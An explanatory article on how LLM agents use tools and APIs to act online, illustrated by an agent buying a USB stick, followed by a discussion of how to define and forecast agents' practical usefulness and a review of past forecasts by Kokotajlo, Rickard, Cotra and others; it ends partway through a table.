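# Forecasting when LLM agents that act through internet APIs become useful, and judging whether they have

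## What an LLM agent is and how it acts through an API

An LLM agent is software that carries out a task over many steps, with a large language model (LLM) choosing each step. Developers build them to write code, answer customers and, increasingly, act on the internet for someone, such as by buying a product, booking a table, sending an email or filing a form. Since 2021 people have tried to forecast when agents that act on the internet will work well enough to rely on, and have disagreed about what evidence would show that they do. Agents are hard to judge partly because they have several parts, and a failed purchase may come from the language model, the program around it, or the shop.

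A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that developers train on text and that produces text. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out in an early 2024 explainer that text covers much more than conversation. Computer code is text, and so are chess moves and commands to a machine. Many models also accept images and sound. But a model cannot act on its own. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement that first connected ChatGPT to outside services, explains that a language model can only emit text and that another process must follow the instructions in it. If someone asks a model without tools for a USB stick, it can list the steps for getting one, but the user must carry them out.

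An application programming interface (API) lets one program request an action from another, such as placing an order, without using a web page. The first program sends a short message to a fixed address on the service's computers, and the service replies in a fixed format. Many APIs use JSON, a format for writing labelled values as plain text. Companies relied on APIs long before language models existed, for example to let a travel site query an airline's booking system. An LLM can write API requests because they are text.

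Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, defined an LLM agent in 2023 as an LLM combined with a program that executes the actions the LLM selects and relays the outcomes to it. Among other things, the program also stores the history of actions and observations. Engineers call this program, together with its memory and prompts, the scaffold or scaffolding.

### The agent loop

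The developer first gives the model a list of tools, which are functions the model can request. Each tool's definition contains a name, a description of when to use it and the inputs it requires. For example, the weather tool in OpenAI's *Function calling* requires a location. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding program turns it into an API request or other action.

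Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop in five steps, which are much the same for other companies' models:

1. The program sends the model the user's goal and the list of tools.
2. The model returns one or more tool calls, with a signal that it has stopped for the results.
3. The program runs each tool and collects the output.
4. The program sends a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool results.
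5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the model keeps returning tool calls.

The loop usually ends when the model produces a final answer. It can also end because the reply reached a length limit or the model refused, and the program has to handle those cases separately. The model never runs anything itself. It receives a tool's description and, later, the result, but never the tool's code. In this basic form, its only record of the task is what the program sends it, so the program sends the earlier messages again in step 4.

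Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, described the same process in mathematical terms. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *oₜ* and takes an action *aₜ*. Its context is everything that has happened so far:

*cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)*

A policy, written *π(aₜ | cₜ)*, gives the probability of each action in that context, and in an LLM agent the model supplies the policy. ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from *A* to *A ∪ L*, where *L* is the space of language. This lets the model write a "thought", which is added to the context for the next step but changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation. When buying a product, for example, the model might write that the cheapest one would arrive too late.

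### A worked example: "buy me a USB stick"

Suppose a user types "buy me a USB stick" to an agent that has tools to search a catalogue and to create, update and complete an order. The tool names and products below are invented. The order requests follow OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, which sets out how shops accept orders placed through ChatGPT. The spec is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes as an open standard created by Stripe (a payments company), OpenAI and Meta.

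The request leaves out the capacity, the price limit and the delivery address. The agent can ask for these, or the scaffold can supply them from saved preferences. The model then writes its first tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "search_products",
  "arguments": {
    "query": "USB stick",
    "min_capacity_gb": 32,
    "max_price_usd": 10
  }
}
```

The program reads the name, runs the matching search and returns the results. According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, each merchant in OpenAI's system supplies a feed of product identifiers, prices, stock levels and delivery options, and can refresh it as often as every 15 minutes. Say the search returns three sticks: one at $2.50 that is out of stock, one at $3.00, and one at $7.00 with more capacity than the user needs. The model compares them in text, without an API request, and chooses the $3.00 stick.

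Its next tool call creates the order, and the program turns that call into a request to the shop:

```
POST /checkout_sessions
{ "items": [ { "id": "usb_32gb", "quantity": 1 } ],
  "fulfillment_address": { "city": "San Francisco", ... } }
```

The shop replies with the full state of the cart and a session identifier, which the agent must include in each later request so that the shop can find the right cart. In the specification's example, which also has an item at $3.00, the shop adds $0.30 in tax and $1.00 for the cheapest shipping, for a total of $4.30. If the request had contained no address, the shop could not have offered any shipping, and the order could not have gone through. If the user wants the stick sooner, the agent sends an update that selects express delivery at $5.00, and the total rises to $8.30.

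The status is now "ready for payment", and the program pauses to show the user the total. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced tool calling to developers that June, advised them to ask for confirmation before any action with real-world impact, such as a purchase. Under the checkout specification, the order completes only after the customer clicks "Buy". OpenAI then obtains a one-time payment token from the shop's payment provider. The token has an expiry time and a maximum charge based on what the user selected, which limit how much a mistaken request could cost.

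The program sends the token to the shop, which runs its own risk checks and, if it accepts the order, charges the card through its usual payment provider. If the charge succeeds, the shop returns the status "completed" with the order details. The program passes this to the model as the last tool result, and the model writes a confirmation for the user. The loop ends because the model makes no further tool call.

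The shop may return an error code if an item has gone out of stock, a payment is declined or a sign-in is missing. The error enters the context like any other result, and the model has to respond to it, for example by choosing another stick or asking for another card. The connection may also drop after the shop has received the order. Under the specification, each request carries a unique key so that the shop can recognise a repeat and avoid creating a second order.

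The specification describes the mechanism but does not show how most people buy through ChatGPT. *ACP vs UCP vs MCP*, a guide from the software vendor Alhena, reports that since March 2026 ChatGPT has mostly sent buyers to the merchant's own site, while checkout inside the chat continues as a beta for approved partners.

### API access and computer use

An agent can also buy the stick through the shop's ordinary website. Computer use means acting through screens, clicks and typing, as a person does, instead of through an API. The loop stays the same, but the tool call specifies a click or some typing, and the result shows the screen afterwards. Anthropic offers desktop and browser control as tools alongside the others, and the developer's program executes those calls too.

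| Step | Through an API | Through computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Find a stick | Send a search request and receive labelled prices and stock levels | Type in the search box and read the results page |
| Choose delivery | Send the code of a shipping option | Find and click the option on the page |
| Pay | Pass a one-time token to the shop | Use a card saved in the account, or hand over to the user |
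| Confirm | Receive the status "completed" | Read the confirmation page |

API access requires more advance work from the online service than computer use does. OpenAI's specification requires the shop to build five endpoints (addresses that accept one kind of request each), authenticate every request and pass a set of conformance checks. The shop must also provide a product feed. Computer use requires only a website that the agent can operate and that does not block it. CSET describes two arrangements for signing in. Either the user steps in to log in, or the agent has approval beforehand, through stored credentials or a browser in which the user has already logged in.

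An API reply puts the price in a labelled field, whereas an agent using a screen has to find the price on the page and distinguish it from, say, a crossed-out earlier price. Computer use also tends to take more passes through the loop, because an order that takes one API request may take many clicks. Its advantage is that it can reach operations that the service has not chosen to expose through an API. However, an agent that can read web pages cannot always act on them. ChatGPT's first browsing plugin could fetch pages, but OpenAI, for safety, did not let it submit forms.

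Every service designs its own API, so a developer who wants an agent to use a calendar, a shop and a bank has to write three connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard by which services describe their tools to LLM agents. A service runs an MCP server, which lists the available tools and accepts calls to them, and any agent program that works as an MCP client can connect to it. The version released in July 2026 also gives tools a standard way to pause and request input from the user, such as a confirmation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The server replies that it requires input, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached.

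### Why the scaffold matters

The scaffold determines almost everything the model receives: the instructions, the worked examples, the tool descriptions and the part of the history that still fits in the context window. It also determines how many steps the agent may take and when a person must approve a step. The same model can therefore act well in one scaffold and badly in another.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. They gave 500 shopping instructions to Google's PaLM-540B. A typical instruction asks for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. When the worked example in the prompt contained only actions, the model bought a product that met every requirement for 30.1% of them. When the example also contained written reasoning, the figure was 40.0%. Human experts reached 59.6%.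 On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the researchers kept the reasoning but varied which two of three worked examples appeared and in what order. Success ranged from 48% to 71% across the six versions.

The reason for these gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) re-examined the method on tasks such as ALFWorld and attributed the performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the task, not to the interleaving of reasoning with action. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to affect the results. If this is correct, the WebShop figures are weak evidence that written reasoning helps an agent plan. They are still good evidence that the prompt matters, and the criticism arguably strengthens that point. Both studies concern early prompting methods, so the effect may well differ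 in size for newer models.

Current developer guides still treat the scaffold as a source of errors. OpenAI recommends starting each turn with fewer than 20 tools, though it calls this a soft suggestion. It also advises developers not to make the model fill in details that the program already has. In the USB stick example, the program could insert the session identifier itself, giving the model one less chance to copy it wrongly. OpenAI also proposes an "intern test", which means checking whether a person could use the tool correctly with only the information given to the model. Anthropic reports that its models call certain tools more reliably, and recover from errors better, when developers use the exact formats that appeared in training, so a custom tool that does the same job may work less well.

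### Technical history

The main elements came together in 2022. In September Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) presented a model that clicked, typed and scrolled in a web browser through a Chrome extension, an early form of computer use. ReAct followed in October with its cycle of thought, action and observation. A month later the blogger jmcdonnell, in *The Near Future of AI is Action-Driven*, sketched how the cycle might work in customer service. In the example, an agent looks up the cancellation policy for a meal kit, finds that the order ships in two days, one day too late for automatic cancellation, and refers the case to a human. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins, with Expedia, Instacart and OpenTable among the first partners. Each partner had to supply an API, a machine-readable description of it and a short file explaining the plugin to the model. AutoGPT, an open-source scaffold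 that ran a model in a loop, also came out that spring. In June 2023 OpenAI released models trained to recognise when they needed a tool and to write the call in JSON. The programmer Willison, in *Function calling and other API updates*, described this as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

Later work concentrated on shared standards and finished products. Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024 because, according to its *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source required its own custom implementation. Anthropic's computer use tool dates from the same autumn, and AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* lists versions from October 2024, January 2025 and November 2025. OpenAI released building blocks for agents, including a computer use tool, on 11 March 2025. Consumer products appeared the same year, among them OpenAI's Operator, which works in a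 web browser, and an agent from ByteDance that runs on a smartphone. Standards for shopping also appeared, first the Agentic Commerce Protocol and then, in January 2026, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. Handa and Gupta's *Under the Hood* (2026) explains that businesses can connect to Google's protocol through ordinary APIs or through MCP.

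## Deciding what "practically useful" means before forecasting it

Some people would call agents useful once one has bought a USB stick, while others would wait until they could leave one in charge of a bank account. These events may be years apart, so "when will agents be useful?" can't be answered until someone specifies which event it means. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example from driverless cars. "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, each of which would give a different date.

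Forecasters deal with this by writing resolution criteria, the conditions under which a question counts as answered yes or no. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, recommends a check named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which the writer imagines handing the question to a genuine clairvoyant. If the clairvoyant could not say definitively whether the event happened, the question is too vague. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this check. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several specific questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's GDP rankings before 2050. The question of whether agents are useful also needs to be replaced with specific ones.

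### Five levels of usefulness

| Level | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The agent completes the task once | Someone records it buying a specified item from a real shop |
| Supervised use | The agent is worth using if a person checks its work | Instructing, checking and correcting it takes less time than doing the task by hand |
| Everyday product | People who do not program keep using it | A set share of new users still use it months later |
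| Unsupervised use | The agent may spend money or change records without approval | Users leave it that permission, and its mistakes cost less than an agreed amount |
| Paid replacement | Organisations buy its output instead of human work | A company pays for the agent's work and stops paying people for the same work |

Even a demonstration needs a clearly specified task. In Tom's Guide's *I asked ChatGPT Agent to order a pizza to my house*, the reporter did not tell the agent which pizza to order. The agent put three random ones in the basket, deleted two and then seemed to get stuck. If an agent in that position bought the remaining pizza, nobody could say whether it had completed the task.

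An agent can be useful under supervision even if its success rate is low. Suppose that ordering a stick by hand takes five minutes, instructing the agent takes half a minute and checking its order takes one minute. If the person orders by hand whenever the agent gets it wrong, the expected time is 0.5 + 1 + 5(1 − *p*) minutes, where *p* is the agent's success rate. This is less than five minutes whenever *p* is above 30%. An agent that fails two times in three, which nobody would trust to spend money unsupervised, would therefore still save time if the check catches every mistake.

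Use is unsupervised only if the agent acts without a person's approval. An agent that fills a basket and waits for the customer to click "Buy" is still supervised, however many customers it has. Paid replacement is also narrower than paid use, because a company that buys agents to make its purchasing staff faster is paying for supervised use, not replacement.

### The 2022 argument over definitions

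In December 2022, Daniel Kokotajlo and a sceptical commenter tried to find out what they disagreed about, and spent much of the time on what their words meant. They were writing under a post on the forum LessWrong called *Updating my AI timelines*. The sceptic had predicted that typical LessWrong forecasts would clash with reality over the next few years. Kokotajlo, who in 2021 had published a year-by-year story of AI progress up to 2026, asked which parts of it the sceptic rejected. The sceptic first noted that 2022 was basically over and no GPT model would order a USB stick online. Kokotajlo replied that he had never forecast that one would. In his story for 2022, people were dreaming of such things, but they did not work yet.

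The sceptic agreed with much of the story and retracted the original remark, calling it vague and not meant literally. The sceptic then made a more specific prediction, also in the comments under *Updating my AI timelines*, that nobody would use AI unsupervised in any domain "where correctness matters". This meant that nobody would give it fully automated access to resources such as money or computing infrastructure. Applications would remain in a "twilight of almost working", with a few splashy examples but no real deployment, and AI would stay limited to short, self-contained tasks.

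Kokotajlo expected people to shift the criteria anyway, and asked for definitions. He asked whether an assistant that browses the internet and buys things on Amazon, with the user's permission, would prove the first prediction wrong. He also asked whether the second prediction meant that prototypes of his story's shopping assistant would exist, but none would have more than, say, 100,000 daily paying users.

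The sceptic gave examples instead of discussing the number. The sceptic thought an assistant could plausibly find the best deal on a laptop model the user had named, but not that a user could give it access to a bank account, tell it to buy a new laptop whenever a good-value model came out that was sufficiently better than the old one, and then leave it alone. On correctness, the sceptic excluded jobs such as spam filtering, where a business can tolerate some wrong decisions. Ordering all the materials for a factory would count, because one stupid mistake could stop production.

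These examples are clearer than the phrase they explain, and the levels clarify them further. A shopping assistant with 100,000 daily paying users who approve every purchase would be an everyday product. It would refute the prediction that applications never get past almost working, but not the prediction about unsupervised use. The standing order for laptops does test unsupervised use, but unlike the first laptop order, it both gives the agent permission to pay and requires it to judge what is good value. The sceptic's wording does not settle the case in between, where an agent has standing permission to replace a broken laptop with the same model.

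They also disagreed about GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. Kokotajlo offered it as an application that already worked. The sceptic objected that a human was involved in everything it did, and that a productivity tool does not replace anyone. Kokotajlo had supervised use in mind, while the sceptic was thinking of paid replacement. A third commenter thought the distinction made no difference, since people were already connecting similar models to programs that ran the models' code.

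### Cotra's and Kokotajlo's personal criteria

Some forecasters avoid part of the work of defining usefulness by asking whether they would use an agent themselves. Around the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra, a grant-maker who had funded benchmarks for agents, said she had been expecting an off-the-shelf agent that could book flights, reserve restaurants and shop for simple goods well enough for her to actually use it. She had expected this before agents could do coding tasks of an hour or more, but the coding ability came first. Agents can therefore be more useful for programming than for shopping, so a forecast has to specify the kind of task as well as the level of usefulness.

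Cotra's criterion applies the everyday-product level to one user, herself. The words "off-the-shelf" usefully rule out agents that a programmer has to assemble. But only Cotra can say whether the criterion has been met. She also mentioned that she did not regularly use AI systems in her work, so winning her over might take a better product than winning over an average customer.

Kokotajlo, who does not write code, gave his criterion in the comments under Newman's *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (2025). He asked whether he could describe a machine-learning experiment or a website to agents in a chat and have them produce it at least as quickly and as well as a competent professional. The agents would then replace engineers he would otherwise have to hire, which is paid replacement from a single employer's point of view. He later proposed a version that specified how much human help the agent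 would get. He would give it his documents on a research agenda, and it would do the work and report back, with no help beyond one 20-minute conversation a day.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* is a good example of how to make a personal criterion more exact. The author listed tasks from the job and counted one as completed only if the result was good enough that the author would want to use it in practice. The AI had to work alone, except on one task where it would get two rounds of comments. The author gave a 10% chance that AI could move an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website by the end of 2026, even very slowly, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. Readers still have to trust the author's judgment of quality, but they know the task, the dates and the help allowed.

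### Writing a question for each level

A question must also specify a success rate, a price and a judge if people who didn't write it are to resolve it. The questions below are invented and all concern shopping. Another forecaster could defend different numbers, but the question must state some number before anyone makes a forecast.

| Level | Task | Success rate | Price | Permitted human help | Deadline | Who decides |
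|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Buy a named USB stick from a public online shop | 1 success in 10 attempts | No limit | User supplies address and card, and approves payment | 30 June 2027 | A named judge, from unedited recordings of all ten attempts |
| Supervised use | Prepare orders for 100 shopping requests that outsiders wrote | 90 correct orders | Agent fees under $0.50 an order | One answer and one approval, taking under two minutes in total | 31 December 2027 | Two testers with no stake in the result, and a third if they disagree |
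| Everyday product | Shop for people who do not program | 100,000 daily paying users, and 40% of new users still buying in their sixth month | At most $20 a month | Approval of each payment, and no set-up beyond signing in | 31 December 2027 | A forecasting platform, from the company's figures |
| Unsupervised use | Keep 100 small offices in supplies for three months | 99.5% of orders correct, and no mistake above $200 | Fees and losses under $50 per office per month | A description of needs and a spending limit at the start | 31 December 2028 | An accountant with access to every order |
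| Paid replacement | Place routine orders for ten companies with over 500 staff each | No more errors than employees made the year before | Less than the companies paid for the human work | The supplier's own staff may handle 5% of orders | 31 December 2029 | A panel of three, from contracts and payroll records |

The table leaves out the fine print, which decides the awkward cases. In full, the question about unsupervised use might read:

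> Will an LLM agent keep 100 small offices in supplies for three consecutive months, ending before 1 January 2029, without anyone approving an order? Each office describes its needs and sets a spending limit at the start. An order is correct if the office would have accepted it from an employee. Wrong goods count as mistakes even if the shop refunds them, and so do shortages the agent could have prevented, but late deliveries by the shop do not. At least 99.5% of orders must be correct, no mistake may cost more than $200, and fees and losses together must stay below $50 per office per month. The answer is No if any office withdraws permission because of a mistake. If the accountant cannot obtain the records, the judge annuls the question.

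The last sentence is a fall-back criterion, which Metaculus recommends in case a source of data disappears. The everyday-product question needs one most, because the company behind the shopping product may never publish its figures. A survey by a named organisation could be used instead. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it, so the question resolved No.

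Annulment also has a drawback, because forecasters may get nothing for their work. Even a question about an everyday errand can be annulled. In January 2025, about 1,300 people forecast on Metaculus' *Will US residents be able to order Starbucks delivery* (2025), a question about ordering through one of several major AI interfaces before 2026. They put the chance at 75%, and Metaculus annulled the question 20 days after it opened.

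The higher levels also take more work to judge. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and it does not let a question's author decide the outcome. Someone else would have to run a trial in 100 offices and publish a result that Metaculus could look up. This is one reason public questions tend to be about launches and benchmark scores, which are easy to check but are weaker evidence of whether an agent is useful.

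### How both sides can claim to have won

Grugett, in *Will AI agents be able to regularly code small features for us*, set up a question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Given a paragraph of description, an agent had to produce a change to the site's code that needed only a few comments, within 30 minutes and "fairly reliably". The question gave no number for "regularly" or "small feature". At the end of the year, Grugett tried one small feature, the agent built it, and he resolved the question Yes. One trader thought the feature sounded more like a snippet, and said better examples should be easy to find if agents did this regularly. Others had already posted some, including a nine-file change that added a tool for deleting spam comments, and the trader accepted them. Another trader asked whether it counted if he rewrote most of the code. Grugett himself thought either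 answer was defensible.

Manifold's *Will AI automate GUIs by end of 2024?* set a much more concrete test. On 1 January 2025, the author would put on a blindfold and have 30 minutes to get an agent to resolve the question as Yes, using only voice commands. Traders learned a month after the deadline, in an update dated 1 February 2025, that the agent also must not need custom code. This condition distinguishes an everyday product from a programmer's demonstration.

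Launches cause the same confusion. On a Manifold question about the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the case for Yes relied on the launch of OpenAI's Operator to show that agents had arrived. A launch proves that a product exists, but not that people will keep using it. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 95% chance that a shopping-agent service would reach "significant commercial deployment" by the end of 2026. Taken alone, that phrase doesn't specify whether to count services or sales, so an optimist and a sceptic could judge the same evidence differently. The choice of measure can make a large difference. According to State of AI's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, AI agents influenced roughly 20% of global online holiday spending in 2025, while purchases agents completed from start to finish were still a small fraction of sales.

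Exact terms prevent some of these disputes. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that image models would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. According to the data company Surge AI, a model had to draw three of five scenes accurately, with ten tries at each. Alexander (2025) writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he claimed victory after three months, but that the claim failed an independent evaluation. Forecasters were also overconfident, giving a 90% chance of Yes on the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), which named Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, as the judge and resolved No.

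A model finally met the bet's terms in 2025. Alexander reported in *Open Thread 390* that the other party conceded but complained that Alexander had slightly changed the terms. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the specifics of the bet but disputed that the win showed AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build wholes out of parts.

In Gil's terms, Grugett's question was ambiguous, while Marcus objected that the bet was misaligned, meaning that its wording was clear but didn't capture what he cared about. Tighter wording reduces ambiguity but can worsen misalignment. Gil therefore sees some value in leaving room for a trusted arbiter who follows the spirit of a question, although forecasters then have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. Another remedy is to ask about several proxies at once, as the five levels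 do.

### Whether clicking through a website counts

Suppose a question requires an agent to order a USB stick "through an API", and an agent orders one by clicking through the shop's website. This does not count under the ordinary meaning of the words, because the agent used the page built for people, which an API makes unnecessary. But someone who had forecast Yes could fairly reply that the agent still got the stick delivered.

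The word "API" can also cover too much. When an agent clicks a button on a shop's website, the click begins as a tool call, which the surrounding program passes to the browser through an interface. The web page then sends its own requests to the shop's servers. On a loose reading, every online purchase therefore goes through an API. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the ways a technical question can miss what it was meant to capture, and counting these clicks as API use is a good example. A stricter rule would require the agent's program to send the order directly to an interface that the shop offers to other programs, without loading the shop's website. The judge would need the request log to apply this rule, because the customer receives the same parcel either way.

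Whether to adopt the strict rule depends on why someone wants to know. A shop deciding whether to build an interface for agents should keep "API" in the question, but someone who only wants errands done should remove it and accept either route. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a LessWrong post about resolving forecasts, recommends letting intent guide the decision when ambiguity remains, so the question's author should write the intent down. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that the headline is neither stronger nor weaker than the criteria, so a headline about APIs would fail if the criteria accepted agents that click.

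A forecasting question needs to specify in advance how mixed routes count. When ChatGPT finds a product and sends the buyer to the merchant's own site to pay, the answer under the strict rule is No, and it is doubtful whether the agent has bought anything. A forecaster interested in both routes can write two questions with the same task, success rate and deadline, one for orders through the shop's API and one for orders by any route.

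## What forecasters have said since 2021, and how it turned out

Few well-known forecasts about agents included resolution criteria, so anyone who scores them must first decide what level of usefulness the forecaster meant. Several forecasters expected agents to run simple errands before they could do serious programming, but agents could do serious programming first.

### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

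Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* (2021), the year-by-year story that he and the LessWrong sceptic later argued about, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then described 2023 as if that had happened, and so on for each later year. He gave no probabilities and expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

In the story, people in 2022 dream of assistants that can take an instruction such as "Buy me a USB stick", search the web, perhaps compare prices and reviews, and make the purchase. A "smart buyer" skill would be several linked prompts that a larger system calls when a user wants to buy something. Kokotajlo called such systems bureaucracies, roughly what engineers now call scaffolds. They aren't very useful in 2022, and most of the new apps still fail in 2023. Some start working in 2024, but developers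 can't get them to do most tasks acceptably every time. In 2026 assistants finally work for "various serious economic tasks", and some workers lose their jobs to automation. The story's main claim about agents is therefore that they would reach the everyday-product level in 2026.

Kokotajlo later told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had made his forecast by repeatedly asking what the obvious next step would be. Models that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could write notes to themselves and search the web, and several of them could then call on one another and check one another's work. He also extrapolated the growth in model size from work by Ajeya Cotra. He thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

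In December 2022, Kokotajlo made a bolder forecast, telling the sceptic that he expected the USB stick purchase to work fine by 2024. That was too early for anything beyond a demonstration. Anthropic didn't release its computer use tool until October 2024, and around the end of that year Cotra still had no shopping agent she wanted to use. When she brought this up, Kokotajlo pointed out that his essay had predicted working assistants in 2026. It had, but a fair score should also include the 2022 comment, which was at least a year too early.

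### How the essay scored

Kokotajlo went through the essay with Collier in early 2026. He counted as correct its prediction that 2025 would bring agents that use their own computers, browse the internet and run for long periods. He also called 2026 the year of the AI assistant, which was still partly a forecast that early in the year. It has held up fairly well, since OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents for the general public, had appeared by the autumn.

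Kokotajlo was wrong about how agents would be developed. In his story, developers train language models to play games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, and this teaches the models to pursue goals. In reality, he said, companies trained them on custom-made problems in mathematics, coding and web research. A system called Cicero did play Diplomacy well in 2022, but it did not lead to the later agents. Kokotajlo also expected assistants to play video games with their users, but he had not considered that processing a game's images would be expensive and bring in little extra revenue.

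His other misses had less to do with agents. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and how much AI propaganda would divide the internet, and he underestimated how many people would use chatbots.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is an outside assessment of the story's first three years. Its author spent about an hour extracting the predictions and marking each one, mostly by intuition, with an occasional web search.

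| Year | Predictions graded | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the rows | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals row doesn't match this sum, because it lists 8 predictions as partly right and 6 as wrong. A reader noticed the mistake but gave the overall total as 37, when the author's 35 was correct. If a right prediction scores two points and a partly right one scores one, the average from the yearly rows is 1.34 out of 2, slightly below the published 1.43.

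The share of predictions that were right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. This is still a good result for a detailed story, particularly as the author found the specific technical claims more accurate than those about society. But it is weak evidence about shopping agents, because the grading gives equal weight to claims about hype, chips and censorship, and stops before 2026, when the assistants were predicted to work.

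Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo and others, was more generous. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but then listed exceptions, including the predictions about propaganda and the date of the Diplomacy result.

### Rickard's ten years and the cost of an agent

AutoGPT and similar programs attracted a lot of attention in 2023. The blogger Matt Rickard, in *Autonomous LLM Agents Are At Least 10 Years Out*, thought people were as over-optimistic about them as they had been about fully self-driving cars. His forecast was about complete autonomy, with software in place of assistants, developers and other office workers, which combines unsupervised use with paid replacement. He did not deny that lesser systems could be useful, and compared them to the lane-keeping in his Honda Civic.

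Rickard listed nine things that agents still needed, and developers have since supplied several of them, at least in part. He complained that programs had to pick commands out of ordinary prose, and in June 2023 OpenAI released models that wrote tool calls in JSON. He wanted a layer of software to control what an agent may do, and the payment tokens in OpenAI's checkout specification do this for purchases by setting a maximum charge. He also expected companies to build more APIs if agents became common. The first item on his list, turning instructions into actions reliably, is harder to call complete.

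Cost was also on the list. Rickard assumed prompts of 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at an average price of $0.05 per thousand tokens, so each prompt cost $0.40. An agent that sent one prompt a second for 2,087 working hours a year would then cost:

*$0.40 × 3,600 × 2,087 = $3,005,280 a year*

Prices have fallen since. Altman (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That looks too high for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's list price for input fell sixfold, from $30 to $5 per million tokens. Altman may have meant the smaller GPT-4o mini. The table repeats Rickard's calculation at three prices and three speeds.

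| Average price per million tokens | One prompt a second | One every ten seconds | One a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (Rickard's price) | $3,005,280 | $300,528 | $50,088 |
| $5 (a tenth of it) | $300,528 | $30,053 | $5,009 |
| $0.33 (Altman's 150-fold drop) | $20,035 | $2,004 | $334 |

Current prices differ greatly between models, but the calculation is easy to adapt because, at one prompt a second, each dollar per million tokens adds about $60,000 a year to the cost.

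One prompt a second is probably too fast for a single agent, because the program can't send the next prompt until the model has finished its reply and the tool has returned a result. If the model produces 50 tokens a second and writes 200 before each tool call, the writing alone takes four seconds. One prompt every five to ten seconds is more plausible, which cuts Rickard's figure by 80% to 90% before any change in price. But 8,000 tokens per prompt is short for a long task, because the scaffold resends the earlier messages each time. Prompts of 80,000 tokens would cancel the saving from the slower speed, unless the provider charged less for repeated text.

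Cost per errand is a better measure for a shopping agent, which is idle for most of the year. At Rickard's price, an errand of ten prompts cost $4.00, more than the $3.00 USB stick in the earlier example. At a tenth of that price, it costs 40 cents. Cost was therefore a good reason to doubt shopping agents in 2023, but is a much weaker one now. Rickard's forecast remains open until 2033.

### The November 2023 dialogue

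In November 2023, Oliver Habryka's *AI Timelines* brought together three forecasters who disagreed about how soon AI would transform the economy. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil at the research group Epoch. Each gave a median estimate for when AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. These estimates are for when AI could replace the workers, and companies might take longer to replace them.

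Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed partly about how long it takes to turn an impressive model into something useful. Cotra said that products in 2023 were as good as she had pictured for 2021. She expected more delay because models were still bad at learning new things from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated the tedious work involved, but thought AI companies would have useful agents for their own research well before the public had useful agents.

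Erdil and Cotra wanted to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would extend a forecast in proportion to its length, so longer forecasts gain more years. Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for surprises. His own forecast for the USB stick was two years, and it took nearly four if the personal agents of autumn 2026 count as success. Doubling that forecast would have worked about as well as adding two or three years, so the case doesn't show which method is better.

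Kokotajlo also sketched a scenario and asked the others how each stage would change their minds. The percentages are their probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive by 2027.

| Stage | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
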